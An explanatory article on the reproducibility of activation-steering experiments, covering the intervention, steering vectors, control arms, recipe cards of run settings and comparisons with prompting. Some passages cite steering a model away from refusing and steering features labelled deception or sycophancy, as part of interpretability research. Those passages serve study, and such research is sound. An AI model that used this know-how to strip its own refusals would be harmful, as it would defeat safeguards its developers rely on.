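# Reproducibility of steering experiments on language models

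## What a steering experiment measures and what each comparison shows

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes internally while it runs, without retraining the model or rewording the request. An experimenter picks a direction, called a steering vector, that they take to stand for some behaviour, such as flattery or refusal. They then shift the model's internal state in that direction and count how often the behaviour appears in the output. Making a steering vector can take less than five minutes on a single graphics processor, as it did in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). Interpreting a change in the count takes more care, and depends mostly on what the experimenter compares the steered model with.

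### The intervention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes how each layer takes the current vectors as input, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a prediction of the next token. A change made at a middle layer therefore feeds into everything the later layers compute.

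The basic intervention is one line:

h' = h + αv

Steering replaces h, the activation vector at one layer and one token position, with h' = h + αv, where v is a steering vector with the same number of entries as h and α is the steering strength. For example, using three entries instead of thousands, h = (1.0, −0.5, 2.0), v = (0.2, 0.4, 0) and α = 3 give h' = (1.6, 0.7, 2.0). A negative α shifts h in the opposite direction.

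The formula doesn't specify the layer, the token positions or how to scale v. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every token after the user's prompt, mostly at layer 13 of Llama 2. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, added theirs at a single position just before the answer, about three quarters of the way up the model. They did not rescale v, whereas Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, rescaled it to length one. The length of the added vector is α times the length of v, so an α of 2 means little unless the length of v is also known.

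### Where the vector comes from

The commonest recipe is a mean difference. Panickssery and colleagues started from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents; "yes" counts as corrigible, meaning open to correction. They ran the model twice on each question, once with each answer letter appended, recorded the activations at that letter, and averaged the differences:

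v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

where a gives the activations at the chosen layer, xᵢ is the question, and yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are the matching and opposite answers. The question is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so most of its content should cancel. Averaging over hundreds of questions then reduces the noise that a single pair of prompts would leave in. The examples need not come in pairs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, simply subtracted the average over texts without a concept from the average over texts with it.

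Averaging cannot remove anything that correlates with the behaviour across the whole set of examples. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations in their pairs always separated by answer letter, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the model. If the answer matching the behaviour always had the same letter, the vector would also encode that letter.

A sparse autoencoder offers a second source of directions, and nobody has to choose the behaviour in advance. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Its encoder computes an activity fᵢ(x) for every dictionary entry, zero for most of them, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from those activities:

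x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training penalises both the squared error between x and x̂ and the total activity, and the second penalty keeps most entries at zero. Each dᵢ, a column of the decoder's weights, is the direction of one SAE feature, and the formula above applies unchanged with v = dᵢ. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the rest is reconstruction error.

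Features come without labels, so a second language model usually reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short label for it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such a label is based entirely on what activates the feature, not on what the feature does to the output. The method of selecting and labelling features also affects how well the features steer. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label SAE features, which then steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of finetuning.

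### Adding and clamping

With an SAE feature there are two ways to intervene, and authors describe both as steering. Adding applies the same push αd at every chosen position. Clamping fixes the feature's activity at a value c. Templeton and colleagues did this by splitting the activations into the autoencoder's reconstruction and its error, replacing the one feature's activity with c, leaving the error alone and running the later layers on the result. Since the decoder only sums its entries, this works out as

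h' = h + (c − f(h)) d

which is addition with a strength that varies from token to token. Suppose c is 10. Where the feature is off, clamping pushes by 10; where it already stands at 8, by 2; where it stands at 12, clamping pulls it back by 2. Adding with α = 10 pushes by 10 in all three places. Clamping to zero removes a feature wherever it is active and does nothing elsewhere, which no constant addition can do.

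Templeton and colleagues measured c in multiples of the feature's maximum activation on the autoencoder's training data, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. They typically needed values outside the range the feature reached on its own to get interesting results. At about 100 times the maximum, the model repeated one token forever.

Wu and colleagues steered with the same SAE features by adding and by clamping, and scored the outputs from 0 to 2. Adding averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088, though the gap shrank to 0.140 against 0.120 at the later layer of the larger model they tested. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so this is weak evidence that adding is better in general, but decent evidence that adding and clamping are different experiments.

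### Four claims and the arms that test them

Steering results often appear as a single before-and-after number, which readers could take as evidence for at least four different claims: that the output changed, that it changed as intended, that this particular direction caused the change, and that steering worked better than asking the model for the change. Luo and colleagues point out that a change in behaviour is not enough to identify its cause. The change may come from the intended concept, a direction that disrupts the model broadly, an accident of how someone built the vector, or a tendency to oppose the user.

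The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher runs four arms, which are conditions with the same test prompts and scoring, and counts the outputs in each that show the target behaviour.

| Arm (invented data) | Outputs with the behaviour | Steered arm minus this arm |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered: no intervention, no added instruction | 20% | +40 points |
| Steered | 60% | |
| Random-direction: a random vector of matched size | 45% | +15 points |
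| Prompt-only: the model simply asked for the behaviour | 75% | −15 points |

Comparison with the unsteered arm is enough to show that the output changed. The rate rose from 20% to 60%, and this 40-point gain would be the headline result.

Testing whether the output changed *as intended* requires the same two arms, but with more measurements on each. The obvious one is coherence, meaning whether the text is still fluent and relevant to the request. Panickssery and colleagues limited their steering strengths because larger ones degraded the writing. Steering can also impair other abilities, so Anthropic ran general-knowledge tests alongside its tests of social bias. Its *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* reports that steering with a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered both the bias score and the accuracy on the same set of questions.

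An average can also hide movement in the wrong direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 on 36 behaviours. Steering had a positive effect on average, but it made the target answer less likely on about a third of the individual test items. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Sometimes the average itself moves in the wrong direction. When Panickssery and colleagues added their sycophancy vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the mean probability of the sycophantic multiple-choice answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the vector also lowered it, from 0.63 to 0.56.

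Gao and colleagues found a subtler failure, in which steering raises the score by favouring an answer's letter rather than its meaning. They built vectors from questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. Under the original letters, steering raised the target answer over its rival by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale, after subtracting the effect of random directions. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the original target letters still gained 3.00 over their rivals, while the answers with the intended meanings lost 0.33. The vectors had largely learned letters here, but on another dataset, of everyday moral judgements, they followed meaning more than letter. It is therefore worth checking each task, which only requires rerunning the steered and unsteered arms with the answers relabelled.

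To test the third claim, the researcher needs arms that disturb the model equally in other directions. Any sizeable push disrupts the later layers, and if disruption itself tends to produce the behaviour, its rate can rise whatever the direction. In the invented example, a random vector raises the rate from 20% to 45%, so 25 of the 40 headline points occur without the chosen direction. Only the other 15 are evidence of specificity, the degree to which the effect depends on this direction. An unrelated-feature arm makes the same comparison with a real SAE feature that has nothing to do with the target, and so with a direction the autoencoder has learned from the model. The example lacks this arm, and a careful reader would want it before attributing even the 15 points to the concept the vector is labelled with.

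The 15-point gain over the random direction is also less statistically secure than the 40-point headline gain. With 50 prompts per arm, and treating the arms as independent samples, the 95% interval runs from about 22 to 58 points for the headline gain and from about −4 to 34 for the gain over the random direction. With 100 prompts per arm, the lower end of the second interval is only just above zero. Fifty prompts is a realistic number, since Panickssery and colleagues used 50 held-out questions for each behaviour.

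The prompt-only arm tests the fourth claim, and the invented vector does worse than the prompt, 60% to 75%. Real results are mixed. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues raised the probability of answers favouring short-term reward from 0.49 to 0.66 by steering, but a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) raised it to 0.81. For hallucination, steering raised the probability from 0.54 to 0.78, while it was 0.52 with the prompt. Steering did better on four of the seven behaviours and the prompt on three, whereas in AxBench prompting beat every steering method. The Llama 2 comparison has no random-direction arm, so it provides evidence on the fourth claim but not the third.

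### Steering as control and as evidence

Which of these claims matters most depends on what the steering is for. Ronge and colleagues describe two roles for it in Anthropic's safety research. The first is control, since developers gain a new tool if turning a feature up or down reliably makes a model less biased or less deceptive. The second is verification, where a successful intervention serves as a sign that researchers have read an internal representation correctly.

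The second and fourth claims matter most for control. If prompting produces the behaviour in 75% of outputs and a vector produces it in 60%, there is little reason to use the vector unless prompting fails in the relevant setting or the two work better together, as they sometimes do. In the short-term-reward case, the system prompt and the vector combined reached 0.94, well above either alone.

Steering can help verify what a feature represents even if prompting controls the model's output better. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they aimed to establish that features have the causal effects they expected, and that they had not rigorously compared feature steering with other steering methods. They called the steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations matched how the model uses its features. Ronge and colleagues take as a working hypothesis that a feature represents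 a human concept only if it responds reliably to the concept in the input and manipulating it changes that same concept in the output. A gain over the unsteered model gives some support for the second condition, but that support is much weaker if a random direction produces most of the same gain.

The labels being tested include deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. Suppose a team turns down a feature labelled "deception" and the model makes fewer false statements. If a random push of the same size reduces false statements equally, the team has learned that disturbing this model reduces them, but has no new reason to think they could detect lying by monitoring the feature.

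## The recipe card: settings that must be recorded and exported

A recipe card is a short, complete record of one steering run's settings, preferably in a file that software can load. Anyone who compares arms assumes that someone else could rerun the steered arm. A paper that gives only "layer 13, α = 2" leaves out most of what a second team would need, since many different interventions fit those two numbers.

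"Recipe card" is only a descriptive name, since the steering papers cited here follow no shared reporting standard. The closest existing documents are model cards and conference reproducibility checklists, which have other purposes. Developers publish a model card alongside a model to describe its intended uses, limitations and test results, but the card doesn't cover what someone later adds to the model's activations. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors in its checklist whether their paper gives enough detail for others to reproduce the main results. An author who reports the layer and α can honestly answer yes and still leave out how long the vector was or which tokens received it.

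### The model and the text it receives

The publisher of a model can update its files, including the one that controls how prompts are formatted, without renaming the model. The card therefore needs the identifier of the exact revision as well as the model's name. It also needs the numerical precision, because people run the same weights in 32-bit, 16-bit or more compressed formats, and each format rounds differently. Even if the model always picks the most probable next token, a tiny rounding difference can change the pick when two tokens are almost tied, and the two runs then continue different texts.

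Chat models also use a template, a fixed set of markers around each user and assistant turn. If a team extracts a vector under one template and applies it under another, the activations it steers come from a different context than the ones it measured. System prompts can cause the same problem without the researcher noticing. The template for Qwen2.5, for example, inserts a short default system prompt when the user supplies none, so a researcher can mistakenly record "no system prompt" on the card. One safeguard is to save the fully formatted input for one test prompt as a list of token IDs.

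### The source of the vector

The card must also identify the examples used to compute the vector, ideally by including the file of examples, and the token at which the researcher read the activations. Papers often treat these choices as setup details. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of the activations matters by changing only that source. They used the same additive intervention and searched the same grid of layers and strengths for each source.

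If the task is to make a model write with lots of emoji, the source text could be an instruction to use emoji followed by an unanswered question, the same text plus an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. From each text, Ye and colleagues read either the last token or the average over all tokens. They counted an output as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable, and they averaged over four families of tasks: mentioning a given thing, adopting a persona or style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers.

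| Source text | Activations read | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no answer | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt, no answer | Mean of all tokens | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean of all tokens | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
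| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Mean of all tokens | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The average success rate more than doubles between the worst source and the best. On all three models, the last token works better than the mean when the source text has no answer, but worse when it has both prompt and answer. The recipe card therefore needs to record both the text and the token position. A team that tried to reproduce the top row but left the answers in the source text would get 0.060 on Llama instead of 0.336, and might conclude that the model can't be steered this way.

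The answer-only sources do worst, even though they're full of the behaviour. Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing activations that precede a behaviour from those that follow it. At the last token before an answer, the model is about to produce emoji, and the activations there are useful for making it produce emoji elsewhere. After the emoji have appeared, the activations may mostly encode their presence.

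One test used tasks such as giving a word's antonym, where the behaviour is complete once the model has given the answer. Activations from just before the answer steered far better than averages over text containing the answer. In a second test, removing the component along a "just before the answer" direction from vectors built from text with answers lowered success on Gemma from 0.521 to 0.305 for the prompt-and-answer source. A good part of those vectors' effect therefore came from information about what the model was about to do.

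The explanation also led to a better recipe. The state just before an answer includes information unrelated to the target, such as the formatting and the particular question. To remove it, Ye and colleagues subtracted the activations produced by a matched prompt that had the same final question and opening words but no hint of the target. For vectors built by averaging, this raised success on Gemma from 0.601 with the ordinary subtraction of negative examples to 0.863.

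The exact figures are the best scores found on each grid, so they overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve. The ordering held when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and scored the vectors on another, at least between the last token of an unanswered prompt and the answer-only average. All three models are small, and Ye and colleagues note that an earlier study of a few persona traits reached a different conclusion about source texts. The case for recording the source is much stronger than the case for using any particular one, and I'd be wary of treating "read the last token before the answer" as a general rule.

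An SAE feature has no extraction examples to record, but its index alone doesn't identify it. "Feature 4,512" is a position in the dictionary of one autoencoder, and the same number in another release, or at another layer, refers to an unrelated direction. The card needs the autoencoder's release, layer and dictionary size along with the index, and it should record whether the researcher added the feature or clamped it. The feature's label is worth including to help readers, but it isn't enough to rerun the experiment.

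### Layer, point in the block and strength

A layer number is ambiguous by one unless the count's starting point is recorded. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), a study of how much steering a model can take before its other abilities suffer, counts layers from 0. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) counts from 1, so its layer 13 is Raj's layer 12. In the widely used Transformers library, the list of hidden states begins with the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so entry 13 is the output of layer 12 counted from 0. A researcher who reads a vector from entry 13 and then attaches the intervention to layer 13, also counted from 0, has measured one layer and steered the next. Writing "layer 12 of 32, counting from 0" removes the ambiguity.

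Each layer, or block, consists mainly of an attention step that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Software can attach an intervention to the input or output of either part, or to the residual stream after the block. Adding v to the feed-forward network's input changes only what that network computes, while adding it after the block changes the running total that every later layer receives. In many models, adding v to the feed-forward network's output has the same effect as adding it after the block, because the model adds that output directly to the residual stream. But Gemma 2 rescales the output first, which would change the size of v.

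The length of v is probably the easiest setting to get wrong, because the size of the change to the activations depends on both α and the length of v. If v has length 6 and α = 2, the intervention moves the activations by 12. A second team that rescales v to length 1 but keeps α = 2 moves them by only 2, and may well report that the effect failed to replicate.

Raj used a different convention again. Seven behaviours gave seven vectors at each layer, and Raj rescaled all of them to their average length, so that the same α meant the same push for every behaviour. That still doesn't allow comparisons between layers or models, because activations are longer in some places than in others. Raj therefore also reported a relative strength:

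η = ‖αv‖ / r

where r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. If the added vector has length 3 and the activations typically have length 12, η is 0.25.

Relative strength (η) makes experiments comparable even when their values of α differ widely. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with a vector of length one and values of α up to 12, at a layer where the median activation had length 12.1, so the largest push was about as long as a typical activation (η ≈ 1). Raj used η = 0.20 when comparing how steering for one behaviour affected the others. Relative strength also tracks damage reasonably well, as Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 across 56 steering conditions between η and the loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

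### Which tokens receive the push

Steering can apply to the prompt, the generated tokens or both, and authors choose differently even though their formulas are nearly identical. Jalal-Kamali added the vector at every token position. Ye and colleagues added it only during generation, and Raj added it from the start of the assistant's answer onwards.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steered only a few tokens of the prompt and none of the generated tokens. This differs from the prompt-only arm, which has no intervention at all. With vectors and strengths trained together, this method scored higher on AxBench than steering the whole sequence. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) similarly reports that, across four models and five tasks, steering for a short stretch, sometimes a single token, often preserved more of the model's general ability for the same amount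 of control. If a card omits the steered positions, a second team could easily steer every token and do more damage than the original team did.

Because of the key-value cache, steering at one token can affect an answer hundreds of tokens long. The cache also causes a problem that appears only in longer conversations.

In an attention step, each token draws on the tokens before it. For every token, the model computes a key vector, which determines how much attention later tokens pay to it, and a value vector, which holds the information they take from it. Keys and values for past tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again.

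If a researcher steers layer 13 at some token, the later layers compute that token's keys and values from the altered activations, and the cache stores them. Later tokens will still attend to these altered entries after the researcher switches the steering off. Bao and colleagues' method works mainly through this effect, by changing what the cache holds for the prompt. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the cache directly, once, instead of repeatedly changing the activations.

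The same persistence can build up over a conversation with several turns. *Prompt–Activation Duality*, a 2026 conference submission described on the project page *Improving Activation Steering*, calls this problem "KV-cache contamination". Each steered answer leaves altered entries in the cache. The next answer draws on those entries and is steered again, so the text gradually loses coherence even if the first turn looked fine. Asking for the persona in a prompt did not cause this decline under the same protocol, so conversation length alone can't explain it.

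The alternative method takes its steering signal from a system prompt's effect on attention, and applies smaller pushes to attention at selected tokens. On persona tasks with Qwen2.5 7B, average coherence drift was −18.6 with standard steering and −1.9 with the alternative, and at the tenth turn the persona showed in 93.1% of cases, up from 78.0%. These figures support the claim that standard steering degrades over a conversation, but they don't isolate the cache as the cause, because the new method also changes the place, size and timing of the push. A more direct test would keep the old vector and clear its traces from the cache after each turn.

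For someone repeating a multi-turn experiment, the practical difficulty is that software can handle the second turn in at least three ways:

- It can keep the cache, so that the new answer draws on steered entries.
- It can discard the cache and process the conversation again with steering off. The earlier answers are still the words of a steered model, but their keys and values are ordinary ones.
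- It can process everything again with steering on, which may now include the user's own messages.

All three could appear in a paper as "layer 13, α = 2, all generated tokens". The card should therefore record what happens to the cache between turns and whether each arm starts with an empty one. Some servers reuse cached entries for prompts that begin with the same text. If such a server doesn't check the steering settings, it could pass steered entries into the unsteered arm, which would make the measured effect too small.

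### Generating and scoring the output

Decoding settings determine how the software turns the model's probabilities into text. Researchers usually report the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. They pay less attention to the maximum length, which can matter a lot for a steered model because steering sometimes prevents the model from ending its response.

Raj first allowed 2,056 tokens per answer, then reran the unfinished ones with a limit of 4,096. After the rerun, 12 of the 288 sets of matched answers contained one that was still unfinished. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and seven came from a single 24-prompt condition in which Raj steered the model away from refusing. Raj dropped these sets before scoring. Another team that scored them as truncated text, or as failures, would get a different result for that condition from the same outputs. The card therefore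 needs a line for the rule used to exclude unfinished answers.

Most open-ended results also depend on an LLM judge, which has its own settings. Jalal-Kamali tested the effect of the judge's prompt, which originally included a short note about what each test item was meant to probe. When the judges relabelled a sample of 216 responses, they reproduced the original label 96.3% of the time with exactly the same prompt and 86.6% of the time without the note. For the category with the finest distinctions between labels, removing the note lowered agreement by 16.7 percentage points. If two teams worded the prompt differently, a gap of that size could hide a real steering effect or create a false one.

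Changing the judge model doesn't always change the conclusion. Ye and colleagues scored all their outputs with one model, then again with another from a different developer, and the main pattern among sources stayed the same. But judges available only through a company's servers can change or disappear, and then nobody can rerun the scoring. Saving the raw outputs and the judge's verdicts at least lets a later team score the same text again.

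The card should record software versions because library defaults change, including those for templates and precision. It should also record the seeds for sampling, splitting the data and drawing random directions, although setting a seed guarantees less reproducibility than people tend to assume.

### A complete card

The card below is for one of Raj's experiments, which steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards sycophancy. Most of the entries come from Raj's paper, but it doesn't give the model revision, the system prompt or the wording of the judge's prompt, so I have invented those and a few other values. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, used to check whether two people have the same file.

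| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model and revision | Llama 2 7B Chat, revision 4c1f9a2 | Revision invented |
| Precision | 32-bit floating point | Raj |
| Chat template | The model's own, from the same revision | Raj; revision invented |
| System prompt | None; checked in the formatted input | Invented |
| Extraction data | 900 sycophancy questions, each with a matching and an opposite answer; file hash 9e07b3 | Raj; hash invented |
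| Activations read | Token carrying the answer, after block 12 | Raj |
| Vector | Mean difference, matching minus opposite answer | Raj |
| SAE feature and release | Not applicable | |
| Layer | 12 of 32, counting from 0 | Raj |
| Point in the block | Residual stream after the block | Raj |
| Normalisation | Rescaled to the average length of the seven behaviour vectors at this layer, 2.0 | Rule from Raj; length invented |
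| Strength | α = +1.5; added length 3.0; typical activation length 12; η = 0.25 | Formula from Raj; values invented |
| Tokens steered | Every token from the start of the assistant's answer | Raj |
| Cache | One turn per prompt, empty at the start | Invented |
| Decoding | Most probable token each time; limit of 2,056 tokens, then 4,096 for unfinished answers | Raj |
| Exclusions | Drop all matched answers to a prompt if any of them fails to end | Raj |
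| Judge | GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort, at most 1,200 output tokens, scores from 0 to 4, steering condition hidden | Raj |
| Judge prompt | Full text in judge_sycophancy.txt, hash 51d8c0 | Invented |
| Software | Python 3.11.11, PyTorch 2.5.1 for CUDA 11.8, Transformers 4.46.3, Datasets 3.1.0 | Raj |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100 | Raj used H100 and L40S processors |
| Seed | 42 | Raj |
| Reference outputs | Ten prompts with their full outputs at α = 0 and α = 1.5 | Invented |

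Raj also promised to release the code and configurations, which may well fill in the missing entries. A card would still be useful alongside them, because readers could check whether layer numbering starts at 0 without searching the scripts.

### Exporting the settings

People can make mistakes when copying settings from a table like this, so ideally the card would also be a file that software loads directly. Existing formats cover some of the settings.

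pyvene is a Python library for intervening on a model's internal activations. *pyvene* (2024), the paper that introduced it, includes an example that saves an intervention and uploads it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with one command. According to Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, a configuration includes the layer, the component (such as the output of the block or of the feed-forward network), the unit of intervention (usually token positions) and the type of intervention. That covers two of the most commonly ambiguous fields, the layer and the point in the block.

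Many of the other settings are supplied only when someone runs the model. One of Wu's examples makes a small story-writing model more cheerful by adding the embedding of a "happy" token at every layer. The vector, its scaling factor of 0.3 and the maximum story length are arguments to the command that generates the text and don't appear in the configuration. In another example, Wu puts a vector into the configuration, but the printed version shows only "PLACEHOLDER" in place of its numbers. Wu also notes that saving works for the library's built-in intervention types, so a researcher who writes a custom function shouldn't count on the export to preserve it.

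The saved intervention consists of more than one file. A test upload, zhengxuanzenwu's *intervention_sharing_test*, contains an 801-byte configuration and a separate 2.75-megabyte file of numbers, whose name gives the layer, component and unit. Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.intervenable base.IntervenableModel*, the reference page for the library's main class, shows that the export doesn't include the language model by default. Whoever loads the intervention has to supply a model, and could supply the wrong revision. A second save command stores the numbers without the descriptive information. Whether to intervene only on the prompt is again an argument at generation time. Loading an export once before relying on it is also worthwhile, because a 2024 bug report on GitHub, *IntervenableModel.save() doesn't save trained model parameters*, describes the main save command leaving out user-trained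 parts of the model, such as an added classifier.

llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, has its own control-vector files. Such a file holds one steering vector per layer and a hint about the model's architecture. Many different models share an architecture, so the hint can't identify the right one. The user sets the strength and the range of layers on the command line, and neither is in the file. The extraction data, chat template and decoding settings are missing as well. People often run llama.cpp with heavily compressed weights, so the precision line on the card is especially important here.

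Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, lets users steer models through a web page or an API. A request specifies the model, the autoencoder, the feature's index and the steering strength, along with decoding settings such as temperature and seed. This is the most convenient of the three formats for identifying a feature, because the index comes with its autoencoder. But the model runs on Neuronpedia's servers, and the request doesn't fix the model's revision, its precision or the software that runs it. None of the three formats covers the judge or its prompt.

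### The zero-strength check

The first run of an exported configuration should use α = 0. The formula then becomes h' = h + 0·v = h, so the intervention code runs but should change nothing.

A run with the steering strength set to zero can be compared with two others. The first uses the same model on the same machine with the intervention code removed. If the model always picks the most probable token, the outputs should be identical, and a difference points to a side effect of the code. The code may convert the activations to a lower precision, for example, or replace them with an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. The second is the original team's unsteered run. If its outputs differ, that suggests a different model revision, template, system prompt or decoding setting.

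Jalal-Kamali made the second kind of comparison. The behaviour was asking a clarifying question instead of answering, and the original responses came from a hosting company's optimised version of Llama 3.3 70B. Steering requires access to the activations, so Jalal-Kamali had to run the public weights separately. With α = 0, the model asked for clarification on 40% of the 50 test prompts, compared with 42% in the original evaluation, and 48 of the 50 responses received the same label in both. The strongest steering in each direction moved the rate from 40% to 0% and 86%, far more than the difference between the two setups could explain.

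Matching labels is a looser test than matching text. A later experiment in the same paper included a run with no intervention code, apparently on the same 50 prompts. It produced 21 clarifying questions, while the zero-strength run had produced 20. The judges' inconsistency could easily explain a difference of one label, since they changed about 4% of their labels on a second reading. The example card includes full reference outputs so that the text can be compared directly, without judges.

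Clamping needs a different check because clamping a feature to 0 removes it. The neutral version leaves each feature's activation at the value the autoencoder computed and passes the result through the same code.

A run at zero steering strength can't test the vector or how it is applied, because multiplying the vector by zero removes its effect. The run would succeed even with the wrong layer, a flipped sign, a vector of the wrong length or the wrong token positions. To catch these mistakes, the team reproducing the experiment has to run the reported strength on a few prompts and compare the results with saved outputs from the original run.

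## The prompt-only arm: comparing steering with asking

A prompt-only arm needs no access to the model's internals, so it is easy to run, but mistakes are also easy to make. In particular, the wording of the request can determine whether prompting or steering performs better.

### Building a matched arm

The prompt-only arm should use the same test questions, decoding settings and judge as the steered arm, with a written request in place of the vector. Bao and colleagues follow AxBench in putting the request before the test question. In their example, the question is how to make a cake, and the request is to mention programming constructs and data structures even if they have nothing to do with the question. That last condition is important because a programming vector pushes the model towards programming whatever the user asks, and the judge rewards programming in the answer. If the request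 only said "mention programming where relevant", the model could reasonably leave programming out of a cake recipe, and the prompt-only arm would score lower because it was given a weaker version of the target.

The request should describe the same target as the judge's instructions. The judge should see only the original question and the answer, because the request would reveal which arm the answer came from.

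The effort put into the two methods is harder to match. A steering vector often comes from dozens or hundreds of examples, followed by a search over layers and strengths, while the prompt it is compared with may be a single unrevised sentence. A fairer procedure is to write several versions of the prompt, try them on the validation questions used to choose the steering strength, and settle on the best one before the test. If the vector was built from examples, some versions of the prompt should contain examples too. The recipe card should then include the chosen prompt, its position in the input and the rejected versions.

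The arms should also be compared at similar coherence, because an experimenter can nearly always get more of a behaviour by steering harder and accepting worse text. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tested vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, adjusting the strength until the answers reached a chosen coherence. On Qwen2.5 7B, prompting scored 71.6 for the traits. An ordinary mean-difference vector scored 74.8 at a coherence of 80, but 34.8 when they matched it to the higher coherence of the prompted answers.

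### How a weak prompt flatters steering

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) included two prompt-only arms. One simply asked for the target, and the other added three examples, each with one answer that matched the target and one that opposed it. The scores below are for broad personality targets, such as expressing autonomy rather than dependence. They run from 0 to 4 and combine the presence of the target, the answer's relevance to the question and its fluency.

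| Arm | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Request only | 2.99 | 2.76 | 2.46 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.10 | 2.78 | 2.58 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 3.04 | 2.70 | 2.97 |
| Request with three examples | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.25 |

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a mean-difference vector beat a plain request on all three models. A prompt with three examples tied with the vector on Gemma and clearly beat it on the other two, so testing only the plain request would have made prompting look weaker than steering. The examples were picked at random from a training set of 70 per concept, so even the better prompt used only a small part of the data available for building the vectors.

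Longer prompts don't always work better. For the most specific sentiment targets on Gemma, adding the three examples lowered the score from 2.99 to 2.71, which is a good reason to choose the wording on validation questions instead of assuming that more detail helps. The comparison also depends on the scoring rule. When only the presence of the personality target counted, the best vector scored slightly higher than the three-example prompt on Qwen and Llama, and much higher on Gemma. Counting relevance and fluency as well lowered the vector's score.

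Even a careful steering study can't show whether prompting would have worked unless it includes a prompt-only arm. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models towards 36 writing preferences, tuning the layer and strength for each while aiming to keep average coherence at or above 75 out of 100. Bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest to produce on both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many vectors worked less well on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to build them. When Subbiah and colleagues applied four vectors at once, most methods of combining them left the preferences weak or absent.

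These are real limits on steering, but they don't show that a model that fails to rhyme when steered would rhyme when asked, or that it would follow four preferences listed in one sentence. Some of the missing evidence may already exist. To build the vectors, Subbiah and colleagues instructed the same models to show or avoid each preference, then used a judge to remove answers that didn't comply. The proportion that passed would be a rough prompt-only score for the short questions.

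### Adding the request to the vector

A combined arm uses the request from the prompt-only arm and the vector from the steered arm together. The combined score minus the prompt-only score shows what the vector adds for someone who already prompts, which is often the practical question. Whether the two reinforce each other is a separate matter:

interaction = combined − prompt-only − steered + unsteered

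A value of zero means that the effects of the request and the vector add together. A positive value means that the combination does more than the sum of the two. The measure is hard to interpret near the top of a scale, because a vector can add at most five percentage points to a request that already succeeds 95% of the time.

Heyman and Vandeputte ran all four arms on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions that a script can check. The steered arm uses a trained vector at a single layer, with its strength fixed in advance. The figures are percentages of instructions followed, and the interactions are calculated from the paper's scores.

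| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Prompt-only | Combined | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 11.6 | 72.5 | 78.9 | +6.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 74.2 | +7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 19.0 | 61.8 | 77.6 | +3.6 |
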